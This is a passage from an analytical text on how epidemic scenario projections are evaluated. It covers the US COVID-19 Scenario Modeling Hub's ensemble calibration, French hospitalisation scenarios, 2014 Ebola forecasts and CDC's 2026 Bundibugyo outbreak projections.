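Vincent averaging makes sense if the models are noisy estimates of one distribution, since the noise should cancel, while pooling makes sense if they are rival hypotheses, one of which may be right. The hub's organisers came to see their models as rival hypotheses. They could not choose between the methods by comparing scores, because there is no outcome to score a projection against if its scenario never happens.

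The better method also depends on how overconfident the models are. Pooling well-calibrated models that differ makes the combined distribution too wide, but the extra width helps when each model's distribution is too narrow. Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026), in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, report that simple pools tend to be too wide for short-term forecasts, for which the Forecast Hub used a form of quantile averaging. For the longer-term COVID-19 projections, where individual models were more overconfident, a trimmed pool did best.

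The Scenario Modeling Hub used a trimmed pool as its main ensemble from Round 4. For each value of an outcome such as hospital admissions, the pool takes every model's probability of that value or less, drops the highest and lowest, and averages the rest. If five models give 0.05, 0.60, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.90 as the chance of 1,000 admissions or fewer, the plain average is 0.60 and the trimmed average is 0.68. Trimming narrows the ensemble's intervals and limits the influence of a single outlying model. But in a round with four teams, it discards half of the submitted probabilities at every value.

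### Whether the scenarios matched events

A projection can be inaccurate because its scenario did not happen or because the model was wrong about what that scenario would lead to. Howerton and colleagues examined these two causes separately in their evaluation of the hub, starting with the scenarios.

Of the 28 factors in the 14 public rounds, 19 could be checked, and the true value of 14 of them fell between the two values the organisers had chosen. The organisers bracketed all eight factors that described the virus or how fast immunity wanes, but only six of the 11 that concerned vaccination. They therefore seem to have been better at guessing the biology than at guessing what people would do, although the tests were not equally hard. To pass, the values for vaccine coverage over time had to bracket recorded coverage for at least half of the weeks. The values for a variant only had to bracket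 most of the published estimates, which were uncertain themselves.

Restrictions and people's compliance with them were among the things Howerton and colleagues could not test, because they found no data detailed enough to compare with the scenarios. Wrong guesses about policy changes best explained the failures of Houdroge and colleagues' projections. The hub's figure of 14 out of 19 may therefore leave out some of its worst guesses.

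Bracketing the chosen factors also did not protect against factors the organisers had left out. Howerton and colleagues treated the rest of a round as invalid once a variant that the scenarios had not allowed for made up at least half of US infections. This happened in 7 of the 14 public rounds, an average of 22 weeks (median 16) into the projection period. Users had less time than that, because the hub published its projections an average of five weeks after the organisers settled the scenarios. Omicron arrived so quickly that the hub never released Round 10.

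From Round 13, the organisers used a factor in the scenarios to represent hypothetical variants that escape immunity, and no later variant invalidated a round. This made the scenarios more durable but also harder to prove wrong. Howerton and colleagues had no data to check how much immunity the later variants escaped, so they counted both of the factor's values as realistic.

### Calibration when a scenario came close

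Howerton and colleagues tried to judge the models only on projections whose assumptions had roughly come true. They first removed 79 of the 400 projected weeks because of unforeseen variants. Another 29 could not be scored because the necessary data stopped in March 2023. For each of the remaining 292 weeks, they kept the scenario whose assumptions were closest to the later data, or two scenarios if the data could not separate them. These "plausible scenario-weeks", as they called them, made up 31% of all scenario-weeks. Choosing scenarios by their assumptions rather than their accuracy was an important safeguard, because picking the most accurate of four projections would have made almost any model look good.

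The table gives the results for these weeks. The last two columns show the ensemble's weighted interval score divided by a benchmark's, so a figure below 1 means the ensemble did better.

| Outcome | Coverage of ensemble's 95% intervals | Median coverage of single models | Score relative to naive model | Score relative to 4-week forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 79% | 40% | 0.54 | 1.48 |
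| Hospital admissions | 80% | 42% | 0.61 | 1.41 |
| Deaths | 78% | 42% | 0.42 | 2.04 |

Combining the models into an ensemble clearly helped. A typical single model's 95% intervals missed more than half of outcomes, even when its scenario was close to the truth, while the ensemble's missed about 21%. Howerton and colleagues describe the ensemble's coverage as near the target, which is generous, since 95% intervals should miss only 5% of outcomes. The ensemble ranked among the top three in 39 of 42 comparisons, although some rounds had only four models to compare it with.

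The naive model was the Forecast Hub's baseline, extended unchanged for up to a year. The ensemble should beat that, and overall it did, but in its worst round for cases its score was more than three times as bad. The 4-week benchmark was the Forecast Hub's ensemble, which used new data every week. A projection made in January for the following June was therefore compared with a forecast made in May. Even if less accurate, the projection could still be useful, because nobody planning in January could have had the May forecast. The comparison shows how much accuracy users gave up for longer notice, and why they should replace old projections with new forecasts as these arrive.

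Averages over all rounds hide large differences between two waves. In both rounds that dealt with the Delta variant, the organisers chose scenario values for its transmissibility that fell on either side of the actual value, and in one round they did the same for vaccination. The projections still missed the wave's timing and size, and scored worse than in any other period. Howerton and colleagues suggest that protection from vaccines waned faster than expected and that people became less careful when cases fell in early summer. The scenarios varied neither factor, so realistic values for the factors they did vary were not enough to make the projections accurate.

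The ensemble followed the weekly course of the first Omicron wave closely for three months and was more accurate than even the 4-week forecasts of cases and hospital admissions. It did well partly because the organisers had early data from South Africa, which had the wave first, and because the variant infected people so easily despite their immunity that differences in immunity between places mattered less.

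The ensemble also often failed to predict increases. Howerton and colleagues classed each two-week change as an increase, a decrease or roughly flat. The ensemble's median was right 43% of the time, the same as the 4-week forecast, compared with 33% for random guessing. But it identified only 24% of the increases and projected a decrease for almost as many others. Using the 95th percentile instead of the median would have caught 46% of increases but produced more false alarms.

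### The weeks left out

An evaluation that drops the weeks when a new variant arrives, and most of the scenarios in the other weeks, could make the hub look more useful than it was. Hospitals cannot skip the weeks when a variant arrives, which are often the ones they most need to plan for, and when they plan, nobody knows which scenario will later count as plausible. The comparison with forecasts is also uneven, because forecasters submit one prediction and cannot have only the best-matched of four scored. Howerton and colleagues acknowledge that their choice could "tip the scales" in favour of the projections.

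They made it because a score on all weeks would mix the failures of the scenarios with those of the models, and a modeller who wants to improve a model needs to tell them apart. This seems right for judging models, but the 79% coverage should not be quoted as the reliability of the hub's advice, because that advice included the choice of scenarios, and an unforeseen variant invalidated those scenarios in half of the rounds.

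Selecting the plausible scenario-weeks also did not fully separate model error from error in the scenario assumptions. If the models were well calibrated and the chosen scenarios were the closest to events, the plausible scenario-weeks should have scored best. They did so in only 24 of 42 comparisons, and in the other 18, projections that used less accurate assumptions or included the invalid weeks scored better.

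Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, explain how this can happen. Let M(s) be the model's projection for scenario s, T(s) what would truly have happened in that scenario, and T(a) what happened under the actual conditions a. Then

M(s) − T(a) = [M(s) − T(s)] + [T(s) − T(a)]

The first bracket is the model's error and the second is the effect of the scenario not matching events, and the two can cancel out. Suppose a model projects 100,000 hospital admissions if 50% of the population gets vaccinated. Only 40% do, and there are 100,000 admissions, so the projection looks perfect. But if 50% had been vaccinated, there would have been only 80,000 admissions, so the projection was 20,000 too high and the lower vaccination rate hid the error.

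Howerton and Lessler conclude that evaluators should rarely rely on plausible scenarios alone, and they propose two alternatives. Both use differences between places, such as their vaccination rates. In the first, each team reruns its model with the vaccination rate that each state reached. Evaluators measure the errors, fit a curve relating them to the vaccination rate, and use it to estimate the likely error at the original scenario's rate. In the second, evaluators fit a statistical model to the observed outcomes, estimate how many people would have fallen ill at the scenario's vaccination rate, and compare the projection with that estimate.

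The methods were tested on simulated epidemics in 50 places, where the outcome of every scenario could be calculated. The plausible-scenario method gave systematically biased estimates of the models' errors. The rerun method recovered the full distribution of errors in 14 of 20 cases and the statistical method in 10 of 20, and both estimated the average error better than the plausible-scenario method did. The test was easy because the data were perfect and the models had nearly the same structure as the simulated epidemics. In practice, teams rerunning an old model may be tempted to use what they have learned since. Statistical estimates can be confounded because states with high vaccination rates also differ from other states in age, wealth and caution.

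### French scenarios compared with events

A French study applied a similar filter and found that most of the scenarios were too pessimistic. Starck and Langevin (2023), in *Retrospective analysis of COVID-19 hospitalization modelling scenarios which guided policy response*, examined reports by the Pasteur Institute and EPIcx laboratory modelling groups, the two that informed French policy. Their October 2024 revision identified 37 reports with scenarios extending more than two weeks ahead. They excluded 13 because events had contradicted their assumptions, and 14 more for other reasons, such as repeating earlier results or covering only particular regions.

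For six of the remaining ten reports, the actual numbers of hospital admissions or intensive-care patients were below the best case. For one they were above the worst case, and for three they were within the range. One of those three matched its best case, so the actual numbers were at or below the best case for seven of the ten reports. All three reports whose range contained the outcome were updates of reports published within the previous month. On 26 July 2021, for example, modellers projected a peak of between 1,000 and 4,000 hospital admissions a day. The actual numbers were about half the best case, and ten days later a new report roughly halved the projections.

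Ten reports are not much evidence of a general bias. If misses were equally likely in either direction, at least six out of seven would fall on the same side about 12% of the time. The reports are also not independent, because nine of them came from the Pasteur Institute and several dealt with the same wave. Their ranges had no stated probability of containing the outcome.

Starck and Langevin's filter also doesn't remove all scenario error. They could check whether France had a lockdown or a health pass, but not whether people cut their contacts as much as a scenario assumed. Some of the overestimation may therefore have occurred because people were more careful than expected, perhaps in response to the projections. That part of the error would come from the scenario's assumptions rather than the model, but the range would still have been no more useful to a hospital manager.

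The filter also removed a very influential report, as such filters tend to. When President Emmanuel Macron announced a national lockdown in October 2020, he described the worst case in a report of 26 October as unavoidable. The lockdown invalidated the report's assumptions within days, so Starck and Langevin could not test it.

Of the 16 reports whose assumptions held, modellers themselves had publicly compared only 4 with later events, and the 4 they chose were more accurate than the rest. In one case, according to Starck and Langevin, the modellers compared events with a curve that matched none of the scenarios in the original report. An outside evaluator who checks every report helps guard against these problems, even if some individual judgements are debatable.

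### Whether anyone tested the differences between scenarios

Coverage and interval scores measure how close a projection came to what happened. An official deciding whether to recommend a vaccine needs to know the difference between the scenarios with and without the recommendation. A model can project events accurately and still get this difference wrong, or the reverse. Suppose a model projects 100,000 hospital admissions without a booster campaign and 90,000 with one. The campaign goes ahead, and there are 90,000 admissions. The projection matched the outcome, but if there would have been only 92,000 admissions without the campaign, the model exaggerated the benefit fivefold. A model that projected 150,000 and 148,000 would have scored badly even though it estimated the benefit correctly.

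Howerton and colleagues say that their evaluation did not assess these differences. Yet Rounds 14 and 15 directly informed the US decision to recommend updated boosters for a wide range of ages from September 2022.

In a later round, the hub published projections from nine teams for the year to April 2025. They came out in June 2024, before a CDC advisory committee met to discuss vaccine recommendations. The six scenarios combined three possible recommendations with two rates at which the virus escaped immunity. *Scenario Projections of COVID-19 Burden in the US, 2024-2025* (Loo, Jung and colleagues, 2025) reports the results and compares them with events. With rapid immune escape, the teams projected that vaccinating high-risk groups would prevent 8% of hospital admissions and that a recommendation for everyone would prevent 11%. The broader recommendation would thus prevent about 28,000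 more admissions (95% confidence interval 13,000 to 43,000).

The CDC recommended the vaccine for everyone, and the ensemble's 95% intervals for weekly deaths in the matching scenarios contained close to 95% of outcomes. But the timing was wrong in all six scenarios, which projected a winter peak. A large wave came in August 2024 and a smaller one in January. The previous year's projections by Bi, Bandekar and colleagues (2025), in *Annual Hospitalizations for COVID-19, Influenza, and Respiratory Syncytial Virus, United States, 2023–2024*, captured the combined winter peak of three diseases but similarly missed COVID-19's several waves.

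Loo and colleagues argue that the projections are valuable for comparing vaccination policies rather than for forecasting. This is reasonable, because an error that affects two scenarios equally disappears when one is subtracted from the other. That helps to explain why the interval for the 28,000 is so much narrower than the one for total admissions, 400,000 to 1.2 million. But an error in the timing of admissions may not affect the scenarios equally, because the vaccine became available in September, after the summer wave. Suppose that vaccination prevents 20% of admissions from October onwards. If 75% of the year's admissions would otherwise come in that period, it prevents 15% of the annual total, but if only 45% would, it prevents 9%. Loo and colleagues acknowledge that missing the summer wave may have led them to overestimate the benefit. Such an error probably wouldn't change the ranking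 of the policies, but it might change the result of a calculation of whether the wider programme was worth its cost.

The narrow interval also reflects agreement among the nine teams, which shared important assumptions. All nine assumed the new vaccine was 75% effective against hospitalisation when it came out, a figure based on a Danish study of the previous vaccine. If the true figure was 50%, every team would have overstated the benefit, and comparing their results would not have revealed the error.

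Howerton and Lessler's methods could in principle also test the projected differences between scenarios. The error in a projected difference is the model's error in one scenario minus its error in the other, and the methods estimate both. So far, Howerton and Lessler have demonstrated this only on simulated epidemics. Applying it to a real round would require factors that can be measured afterwards and vary enough between places. They therefore advise organisers to write the evaluation plan while designing the scenarios.

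## Ebola projections in 2014 and 2026

The COVID-19 hubs could score their models against fairly complete counts of deaths and hospital admissions. Ebola modellers rarely have such counts, partly because outbreaks often start in places with few laboratories. If nobody knows how many people have the disease, modellers don't know what number to start from, and they may not be able to tell afterwards whether their projections were right.

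### The projection of 1.4 million cases

In 2014, during the largest Ebola epidemic on record, Meltzer and co-authors at CDC projected that West Africa could have up to 1.4 million cases by early 2015. They assumed the epidemic would keep growing without further intervention and raised the total to allow for unreported cases. The epidemic ended with about 28,000 reported cases and 11,000 deaths.

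The projection includes unreported cases, which the reported total leaves out, but this explains only a small part of the gap. Even if health workers reported just one case in three, the true total was about 84,000, and the projection was still nearly 17 times too high. Most of the gap comes from projected exponential growth that did not happen. The projection was 50 times the reported total, a difference of between five and six doublings, or about 17 weeks of growth if cases double every three weeks.

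Funk, Camacho and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts*, call the projection a gross overestimate, but note that it later gained a reputation as a "call to arms" that helped to trigger the international response and so avoid the worst case. Both descriptions could be right. The number was badly wrong as a forecast, but it was a scenario projection of an epidemic without further intervention, and governments did intervene.

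Showing that the projection averted the disaster requires evidence that it increased the response and that the response slowed the epidemic. On the second point, Funk and colleagues estimated how the reproduction number changed in Western Area, a badly affected region of Sierra Leone. Their central estimate fell from 2.9 in mid-August 2014 to 1.3 in early November and 0.9 in early December. They think extra isolation beds and growing public awareness both probably contributed, but they could not tell from their data how much each did. If people would have become more careful anyway, the projected 1.4 million was too high even for an epidemic without foreign help.

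Most other forecasts made during the epidemic were also too high. The response is unlikely to explain the errors in forecasts made only two or three weeks ahead, because a forecast can hardly lead to new treatment centres and fewer infections in that time. A more likely explanation is that modellers did not expect transmission to keep falling.

### When publishing a forecast changes the outcome

When a forecast changes how governments respond to an outbreak, it may have no chance of being right. Suppose an outbreak will reach 20,000 cases if foreign governments send help and 100,000 if they don't, and they send help only if the published forecast is above 50,000. Publishing a number above 50,000 leads to 20,000 cases, and publishing any other number leads to 100,000, so no single number can be correct.

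If help instead increases smoothly with the forecast, an accurate number exists, but publishing it may do harm. Let f be the published forecast, and suppose that the number of cases is

y = 100,000 − 0.8f

The forecast is accurate when y = f, which gives f = 100,000/1.8, or about 55,600. Publishing 100,000 would have led to only 20,000 cases, so a forecaster scored on accuracy has an incentive to publish the number that leads to about 35,600 more cases.

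Judging forecasters by the response they provoke would be no better, because it would reward exaggeration, and governments would eventually learn to discount all projections, including those that weren't exaggerated. It is better to publish both conditional projections, 100,000 without help and 20,000 with it. Both can be correct, and governments can compare them to see what their help would achieve, but at most one can be checked against what happens.

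### Weekly forecasts for Sierra Leone

Forecasts for the next few weeks are easier to test. Funk and colleagues began publishing weekly forecasts for districts of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone in late November 2014, and their model informed planning for hospital beds in Western Area. They later evaluated its forecasts for that region over the whole 27-week local epidemic.

Their model resembled the SIR model, with an added stage for people who had caught the virus but were not yet infectious. They let the transmission rate drift randomly from day to day, so the model could follow changes in behaviour or medical care without data on either. Each week they refitted it to the reported cases and used it to project future cases.

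To test calibration, they found the probability that each forecast had given to an outcome as low as the one observed,

u = F(x)

where F is the forecast's cumulative distribution and x the observed number of cases. If the forecasts are well calibrated, the values of u spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a tenth of them below 0.1, half below 0.5 and so on. A statistical test then measures how uneven they are. Funk and colleagues took a p-value of 0.1 or more as no evidence of poor calibration, and 0.01 or less as good evidence of it.

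They compared 16 versions of the model, which differed only in how they ran it forward from the latest data. The table shows the best-calibrated version, the version they published during the epidemic, and a simple statistical model that used only past case numbers. The ranked probability score, like the weighted interval score, equals the absolute error when a forecast is a single number, and lower scores are better.

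| | 1 week ahead | 2 weeks ahead | 3 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration p-value, best version | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Calibration p-value, published version | 0.02 | 0.02 | below 0.01 |
| Calibration p-value, simple model | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Ranked probability score, best version | 31 | 50 | 81 |
| Ranked probability score, simple model | 31 | 43 | 53 |

Calibration worsened quickly as the forecast horizon lengthened, and at four weeks all 16 versions failed the test. The best version also overpredicted cases more at longer horizons, because it held transmission at its latest value while actual transmission kept falling. Its bias rose from 0.13 at one week to 0.44 at five, on a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 means that every forecast lay entirely above the outcome.

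Passing the test is weak evidence of good calibration, because there were at most 24 forecasts for each horizon, all from one epidemic. The simple model scored better at horizons of two weeks or more, even though its ranges were too narrow. Funk and colleagues would first require good calibration, then compare scores only among well-calibrated models. That approach suits a hospital that needs to know its chance of running out of beds, but a user who wants only a central estimate three weeks ahead would have done better with the simple model.

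The forecasters identified the best of the 16 versions in hindsight, but the ranking had hardly changed since early in the epidemic. If they had scored their forecasts every week, they would have noticed that the published version was poorly calibrated and replaced it. They could evaluate only one region because they had not stored the full forecasts for the others.

### What a synthetic outbreak can test

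In June 2015 organisers set up the RAPIDD Ebola forecasting challenge. By then the epidemic had ended in most places, so the teams forecast simulated outbreaks designed to resemble it. In their summary of the main lessons, Funk and colleagues report that combining the teams' forecasts gave better results than any single model, and that forecasts improved with more accurate data and with background information such as situation reports and details of individual patients.

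The organisers of a synthetic outbreak know its true course, including every infection that the simulated health service missed. They can check whether a team's method recovers the true number of infections or the true reproduction number, which is rarely possible in an actual epidemic. They can also run the same outbreak with good and poor reporting, and measure how much the missing data worsen the estimates. A third run without treatment centres would show how many cases the centres prevented, a comparison that nobody could make for the 2014 projection of 1.4 million cases.

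The test cannot show that real outbreaks behave like the simulator. If the simulator and a team's model both assume that people never change their behaviour, the team will do well because of an assumption that is false in Sierra Leone. The combined forecast's success may also depend on the simulated epidemic falling within the range of the teams' models, and a real epidemic may fall outside that range.

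Failure on a synthetic outbreak is more informative than success, because a method that can't recover the truth from an outbreak much like its own model is unlikely to do so from a real one. Synthetic outbreaks can also reveal faults that affect real forecasts. When modellers applied Funk and colleagues' model to a simulated Ebola outbreak, it forecast too many cases, as it had in Western Area.

### CDC's model of June 2026

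On 15 May 2026, the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and Uganda declared outbreaks of Bundibugyo virus disease, a type of Ebola disease with no approved vaccine or treatment. Only two earlier outbreaks were known, in 2007 and 2012. Three weeks later, *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (Mooring, Koval and colleagues, 2026) presented CDC's projections of how far the virus might spread by 22 August.

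The model is a *branching process*, which follows a chain of infections from one person to the next. Each run starts with one person who catches the virus from an animal. The program randomly draws how many people this person infects and the date of each infection. Those people infect others in the same way, until the chain dies out or the run reaches 5,000 deaths. The most infectious fifth of people cause between 30% and 90% of new infections. About a third of infected people die, as in the two earlier outbreaks.

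Mooring and colleagues needed the number of deaths by 24 May to fit the model, but nobody knew it. The DRC had reported 10 confirmed deaths and 223 suspected deaths, so the team fitted the model three times, assuming 50, 100 or 200 deaths. They kept a run if it reached the assumed number by 24 May and its first death occurred by 24 April, and they continued until they had kept 500 runs for each assumed death count.

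From 24 May, health workers in the simulations isolated 20%, 50%, 70% or 95% of people with symptoms, after an average delay of two days. Isolated patients infected nobody. The table gives the results for 50 deaths.

| Share of patients isolated | Runs with 20,000 or more cases | Runs with 4,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 65% | 69% |
| 50% | 17% | 22% |
| 70% | 1% | 3% |

With 70% isolated, 94% of runs stayed below 10,000 cases, but this result depended on how many people had already died, which was unknown. If there had already been 200 deaths, 42% of runs reached 10,000 cases with the same share isolated. Four times as many deaths means that the outbreak had doubled two more times before isolation began. Those doublings took about three weeks in the model, since the estimated date of the first infection moved from 19 February to 29 January. The higher death toll was therefore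 equivalent to starting isolation about three weeks later.

### Why fitting the model did not reveal R0

The supplement to CDC's report, *Model parameters and assumptions for branching process model of Ebola disease outbreak*, shows that Mooring and colleagues started from a median R0 of about 2.5 and had a median of 2.51 after fitting. They learned almost nothing from the fit about how fast the virus spread, because a single death toll is consistent with both a fast outbreak that began recently and a slow one that began long ago.

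A rough calculation shows this. If a third of infected people die, 50 deaths require about 150 infections. Suppose each person infects R others about 15 days later. After n rounds of infection the total is

1 + R + R² + … + Rⁿ = (Rⁿ⁺¹ − 1)/(R − 1)

For R = 2.51, cumulative infections reach 150 after 4.9 rounds of transmission, or about 74 days. Adding 19 days between infection and death puts the first infection around 20 February, within a day of CDC's estimate. For R = 1.37, reaching 150 takes 11.8 rounds, which puts the first infection in early November. Either outbreak would have caused about 50 deaths by 24 May.

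The R0 of 1.37 is an estimate for the 2012 outbreak of the same virus, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.85 to 2.02. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) drew attention to it in its *Overview of available modelling evidence to inform the scale and potential spread* (2026), dated 17 June, and warned that CDC had potentially overestimated the number of infections. CDC's starting distribution for R0 gave values of 1.37 or lower a probability of less than one in 10,000, and values below 2.02 a probability of only about 7%, so the 500 accepted runs were very unlikely to include a slow outbreak.

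The choice of R0 had a large effect on the projections. With 20% of patients isolated, the reproduction number is about 2.0 if R0 is 2.51 and about 1.1 if it is 1.37. Over the next 90 days, or six rounds of infection, the number of new infections per round grows about 66-fold in the first case and less than twofold in the second.

ECDC concluded that many combinations of parameter values could explain the available observations, and that the spread in the projections mainly reflected uncertainty about the outbreak rather than differences in model quality. That seems too generous to CDC's model. Mooring and colleagues acknowledged that estimates of R0 vary widely and that the true value might lie outside their range, but they could have included a low value as a separate scenario, as they did for the death toll. They reported results separately for runs above and below the median R0, but nearly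 all the runs below it still had an R0 of about 1.8 or more.

Their advice to isolate 70% of patients was sounder than their probability estimates. If isolation works as well as assumed in the model, isolating that share brings the reproduction number below 1 for any R0 up to about 3.3, a range that includes both the 2012 estimate and CDC's own.

A test on simulated data could have exposed the weakness before publication. Someone could have simulated a fast outbreak and a slow one, then checked whether the modellers could tell them apart from the death toll on 24 May alone. Genetic data might have settled whether the real outbreak was fast or slow. Viruses accumulate mutations as they spread, so their genetic differences give an estimate of when an outbreak began, and a reasonably precise estimate would distinguish a November start from a February one.

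### Estimating the number of infections from deaths

Other teams tried to work out how large the outbreak already was. *Estimation of the size of the Ebola outbreak caused by Bundibugyo virus* (McCabe, Ebbarnezh and colleagues, 2026) made one estimate from deaths and another from infected travellers. The team started with deaths because they assumed that health workers missed fewer deaths than cases, according to an earlier version of the paper from Imperial College London.

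By 27 May the DRC had reported 240 suspected or confirmed deaths. In a growing outbreak, many of the people who will die have not died yet, so the estimate is

cases = (deaths × share due to Ebola) / (fatality ratio × share of eventual deaths that have already occurred)

The main scenario assumed that 30% of the deaths were due to Ebola, 33% of patients died, and cases doubled every 10 days. Patients who died did so an average of 11.4 days after symptoms began. Given that delay and growth rate, about 48% of the eventual deaths among existing cases had already happened. Dividing the 72 Ebola deaths by 0.33 × 0.484 gives 451 cases.

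McCabe and colleagues gave a 95% interval of 396 to 511, but it covers only random variation in the number of deaths. The assumptions affect the estimate much more. Attributing every suspected death to Ebola, with a fatality ratio of 26% and cases doubling every week, raises the estimate to about 2,520. With slower growth and a fatality ratio of 40%, it falls to 306.

The estimate from travellers was 945 cases in the main scenario, with a 95% interval of 196 to 2,274. McCabe and colleagues took the broad agreement between the two methods as evidence that many cases were going undetected, but ranges this wide could easily agree. The main estimate from deaths was also less than half the 1,031 suspected or confirmed cases already reported, and not far above the 381 that laboratories had confirmed by 3 June. The case for widespread under-detection in May therefore depended heavily on the higher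 estimates from deaths and on the estimates from travellers.

### Estimating it from infected travellers

The traveller method estimates how many people are infected in a country from the number of infected people found abroad. It requires knowing what share of the population crosses a border each day, and it assumes that infected people travel as often as everyone else. Epidemiologists had used it for influenza in Mexico in 2009 and for COVID-19 in Wuhan. Epistorm, a group led by Northeastern University, also used it for the 2026 outbreak, starting from two cases in Uganda's capital, Kampala.

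Kim, Mills and Donnelly (2026), in *Cross-border travel patterns affect magnitude estimates for the Ebola Bundibugyo epidemic*, found that the border between the DRC and Uganda breaks the method's assumptions in two ways. About 1,871 people a day travelled to Uganda from Ituri, the province at the centre of the outbreak, which has 4.39 million inhabitants. Each person therefore had about a 0.043% chance of making the trip on a given day. Suppose doctors detect an infection 15 days after it occurs. If travellers stay in Uganda for weeks, an infected person who crosses on any of those 15 days will still be there when doctors detect the infection. The chance of this is about 0.64%, and three detected cases imply

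3 / (15 × 0.000426) ≈ 470 infections

Kim and colleagues, who allowed the 15 days to vary between patients, got 460.

But most people go home quickly. A border survey in March 2020 found that 64.7% of trips from Ituri and neighbouring Nord Kivu lasted less than a day and another 25.9% lasted up to a week. Someone on a half-day trip is in Uganda at the moment of detection only if the trip falls on the right day. Taking half a day and four days as typical lengths for the two kinds of short trip, the average number of days that count falls from 15 to

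0.647 × 0.5 + 0.259 × 4 + 0.094 × 15 ≈ 2.8

The same three cases now imply about 2,500 infections, more than five times as many. Kim and colleagues' 95% interval is 626 to 6,523.

The second problem changes the estimate in the other direction. All 15 infected people who had entered Uganda by 21 June had gone there to seek medical care, so they can't be used to estimate how many ordinary travellers were infected. Uganda had found no cases among people who crossed for other reasons. That gives a central estimate of zero, which is useless, but it still limits how large the outbreak could have been. Kim and colleagues put the upper limit for Ituri at 1,610.

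That limit is less certain than it looks. With 1,610 infections, the expected number of cases among ordinary travellers to Uganda would have been 1.92, and the chance of finding none would have been e^(−1.92), or 15%. It would take about 2,500 infections to reduce that chance to 5%. The limit also rises if infected people felt too ill to make ordinary trips, and it changes in proportion to the size of the population the travellers came from. People near the border probably cross far more often than people in the rest of Ituri.

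Nobody knows the true total for May, so these estimates can't be scored against it. Kim and colleagues instead checked the assumptions behind them, which required local knowledge. According to Oxford Martin School's *Estimating the size of an Ebola outbreak*, Kim had encountered the problem of short trips while studying hantavirus on a cruise ship, and colleagues in Uganda explained why the patients had travelled. McCabe and colleagues had also warned that at least two of the first three patients had come for treatment. The agreement between their two methods looks like weaker evidence if one method has errors that happen to shift its estimate in opposite directions.

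### What the August count can and cannot test

CDC's projections ended on 22 August. By that date the DRC had recorded 5,514 confirmed cases and 2,642 deaths, according to *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026), from the European Society of Clinical Microbiology and Infectious Diseases. Four days later the case total was 5,794, according to the World Health Organization's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

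The number of confirmed cases does not show whether the outbreak had stayed under 10,000 cases, as it did in nearly all of CDC's runs with 70% isolation, because CDC projected all cases and laboratories had confirmed only some of them. In June, ECDC cited an estimate by the research group epiforecasts that true infections up to 13 June were 3.0 to 10.2 times the number of confirmed cases. In August, an official at Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, said that health workers were detecting only 30–40% of cases (Cullinan, 2026, *Ebola Outbreak May Be Three Times The Official Size*). The next table applies these figures to the count for 22 August, though the June figures may no longer have been right by then.

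| Assumption about reporting | True cases by 22 August | CDC's category |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories confirmed every case | 5,500 | Under 10,000 |
| They confirmed 40% | 13,800 | 10,000 to 19,999 |
| They confirmed 30% | 18,400 | 10,000 to 19,999 |
| True cases were 10.2 times the count | 56,200 | 20,000 or more |

The same count fits all three of CDC's categories. Even with a perfect count of infections, researchers would need to know the share of patients in isolation to tell which scenario had come true. The evidence suggests that this share was low. Health workers can seldom isolate patients they have not found, so if they found only 30–40% of cases, they are unlikely to have isolated 70% of patients. Africa CDC also said that 97% of the previous week's deaths had occurred outside Ebola treatment centres.

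Suppose that health workers isolated about 20% of patients and that the true total was between 13,800 and 18,400. In CDC's runs with 50 initial deaths and 20% isolation, 65% ended with more cases than that, 15% with fewer than 10,000, and 20% in between. The outcome would be lower than CDC's model suggested but not surprising. A lower R0, more cautious behaviour or somewhat better isolation would each explain it, and the case count alone isn't enough to tell them apart. Evaluators of the US COVID-19 scenarios had similar trouble separating errors in assumptions from errors in models, but they had usable data on cases, admissions and deaths.

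Because of under-reporting, the count of confirmed deaths can show that a projection was too low, but not that it was too high. If the confirmed deaths were genuine, the true toll was at least 2,642. Only 10% of CDC's runs with 50 initial deaths and 70% isolation reached even 2,000, so at least one of the assumptions in those runs, including these two, was probably wrong.

The true number of cases can't be determined from deaths either. The fatality ratio among confirmed cases was 48%, compared with about 33% in the earlier outbreaks. If the true ratio was still 33% and health workers had recorded every death, there were at least 8,000 cases. CDC's 95% range for the ratio, 19.5% to 48.1%, gives between 5,500 and 13,500 cases. The ratio may have been high because laboratories missed milder cases, or because patients received worse or later care than in 2007 and 2012.

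By 2 December WHO had counted 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 confirmed deaths in the DRC. That count can't be used to judge projections that ended in August, but it does show that the pace of the reported epidemic had changed markedly. After 26 August, confirmed cases took 98 days to slightly more than double. Laboratories confirmed about 69 cases a day over that period, and 65 a day in the week to 14 November. The steady daily number could mean that each patient was infecting about one other person, or that laboratories and health workers were finding as many cases as they could while others went uncounted.

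The ambiguity follows from simple arithmetic. Confirmed cases C equal infections I multiplied by the share ρ that laboratories confirm, so

growth rate of C = growth rate of I + growth rate of ρ

If infections stay level for a month while the share tested rises from 20% to 40%, confirmed cases double. *Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak and Cross-Border Response* lists expanding testing among the reasons the apparent growth up to July was hard to interpret.

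Revisions to case counts also make weekly forecasts harder to score. Global.health's *Ebola BVD* (2026), which tracks the outbreak from public sources, records how the official counts changed. In one report, the local figures for Ituri added up to 1,706 confirmed cases, while the provincial total was 1,772. Another showed a jump that came mainly from merging provincial databases. Officials did not publish reports for 28 and 29 July. A weekly forecast that missed because of a database merger would get a bad score for a change unrelated to the virus.

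### Where infected travellers went

Modellers also tried to forecast which countries the virus would reach, and these outcomes are easier to observe. In a report of 15 June, ECDC estimated one infected traveller for every 26,000 passengers from the affected area, with a 90% interval of 14,000 to 63,000. The estimate excluded health workers. Nine days later France reported its first case, a health worker returning from a humanitarian mission. Anyone who used the estimate as Europe's total risk would have missed the route by which the virus arrived, although one case does not refute a low estimate for ordinary passengers.

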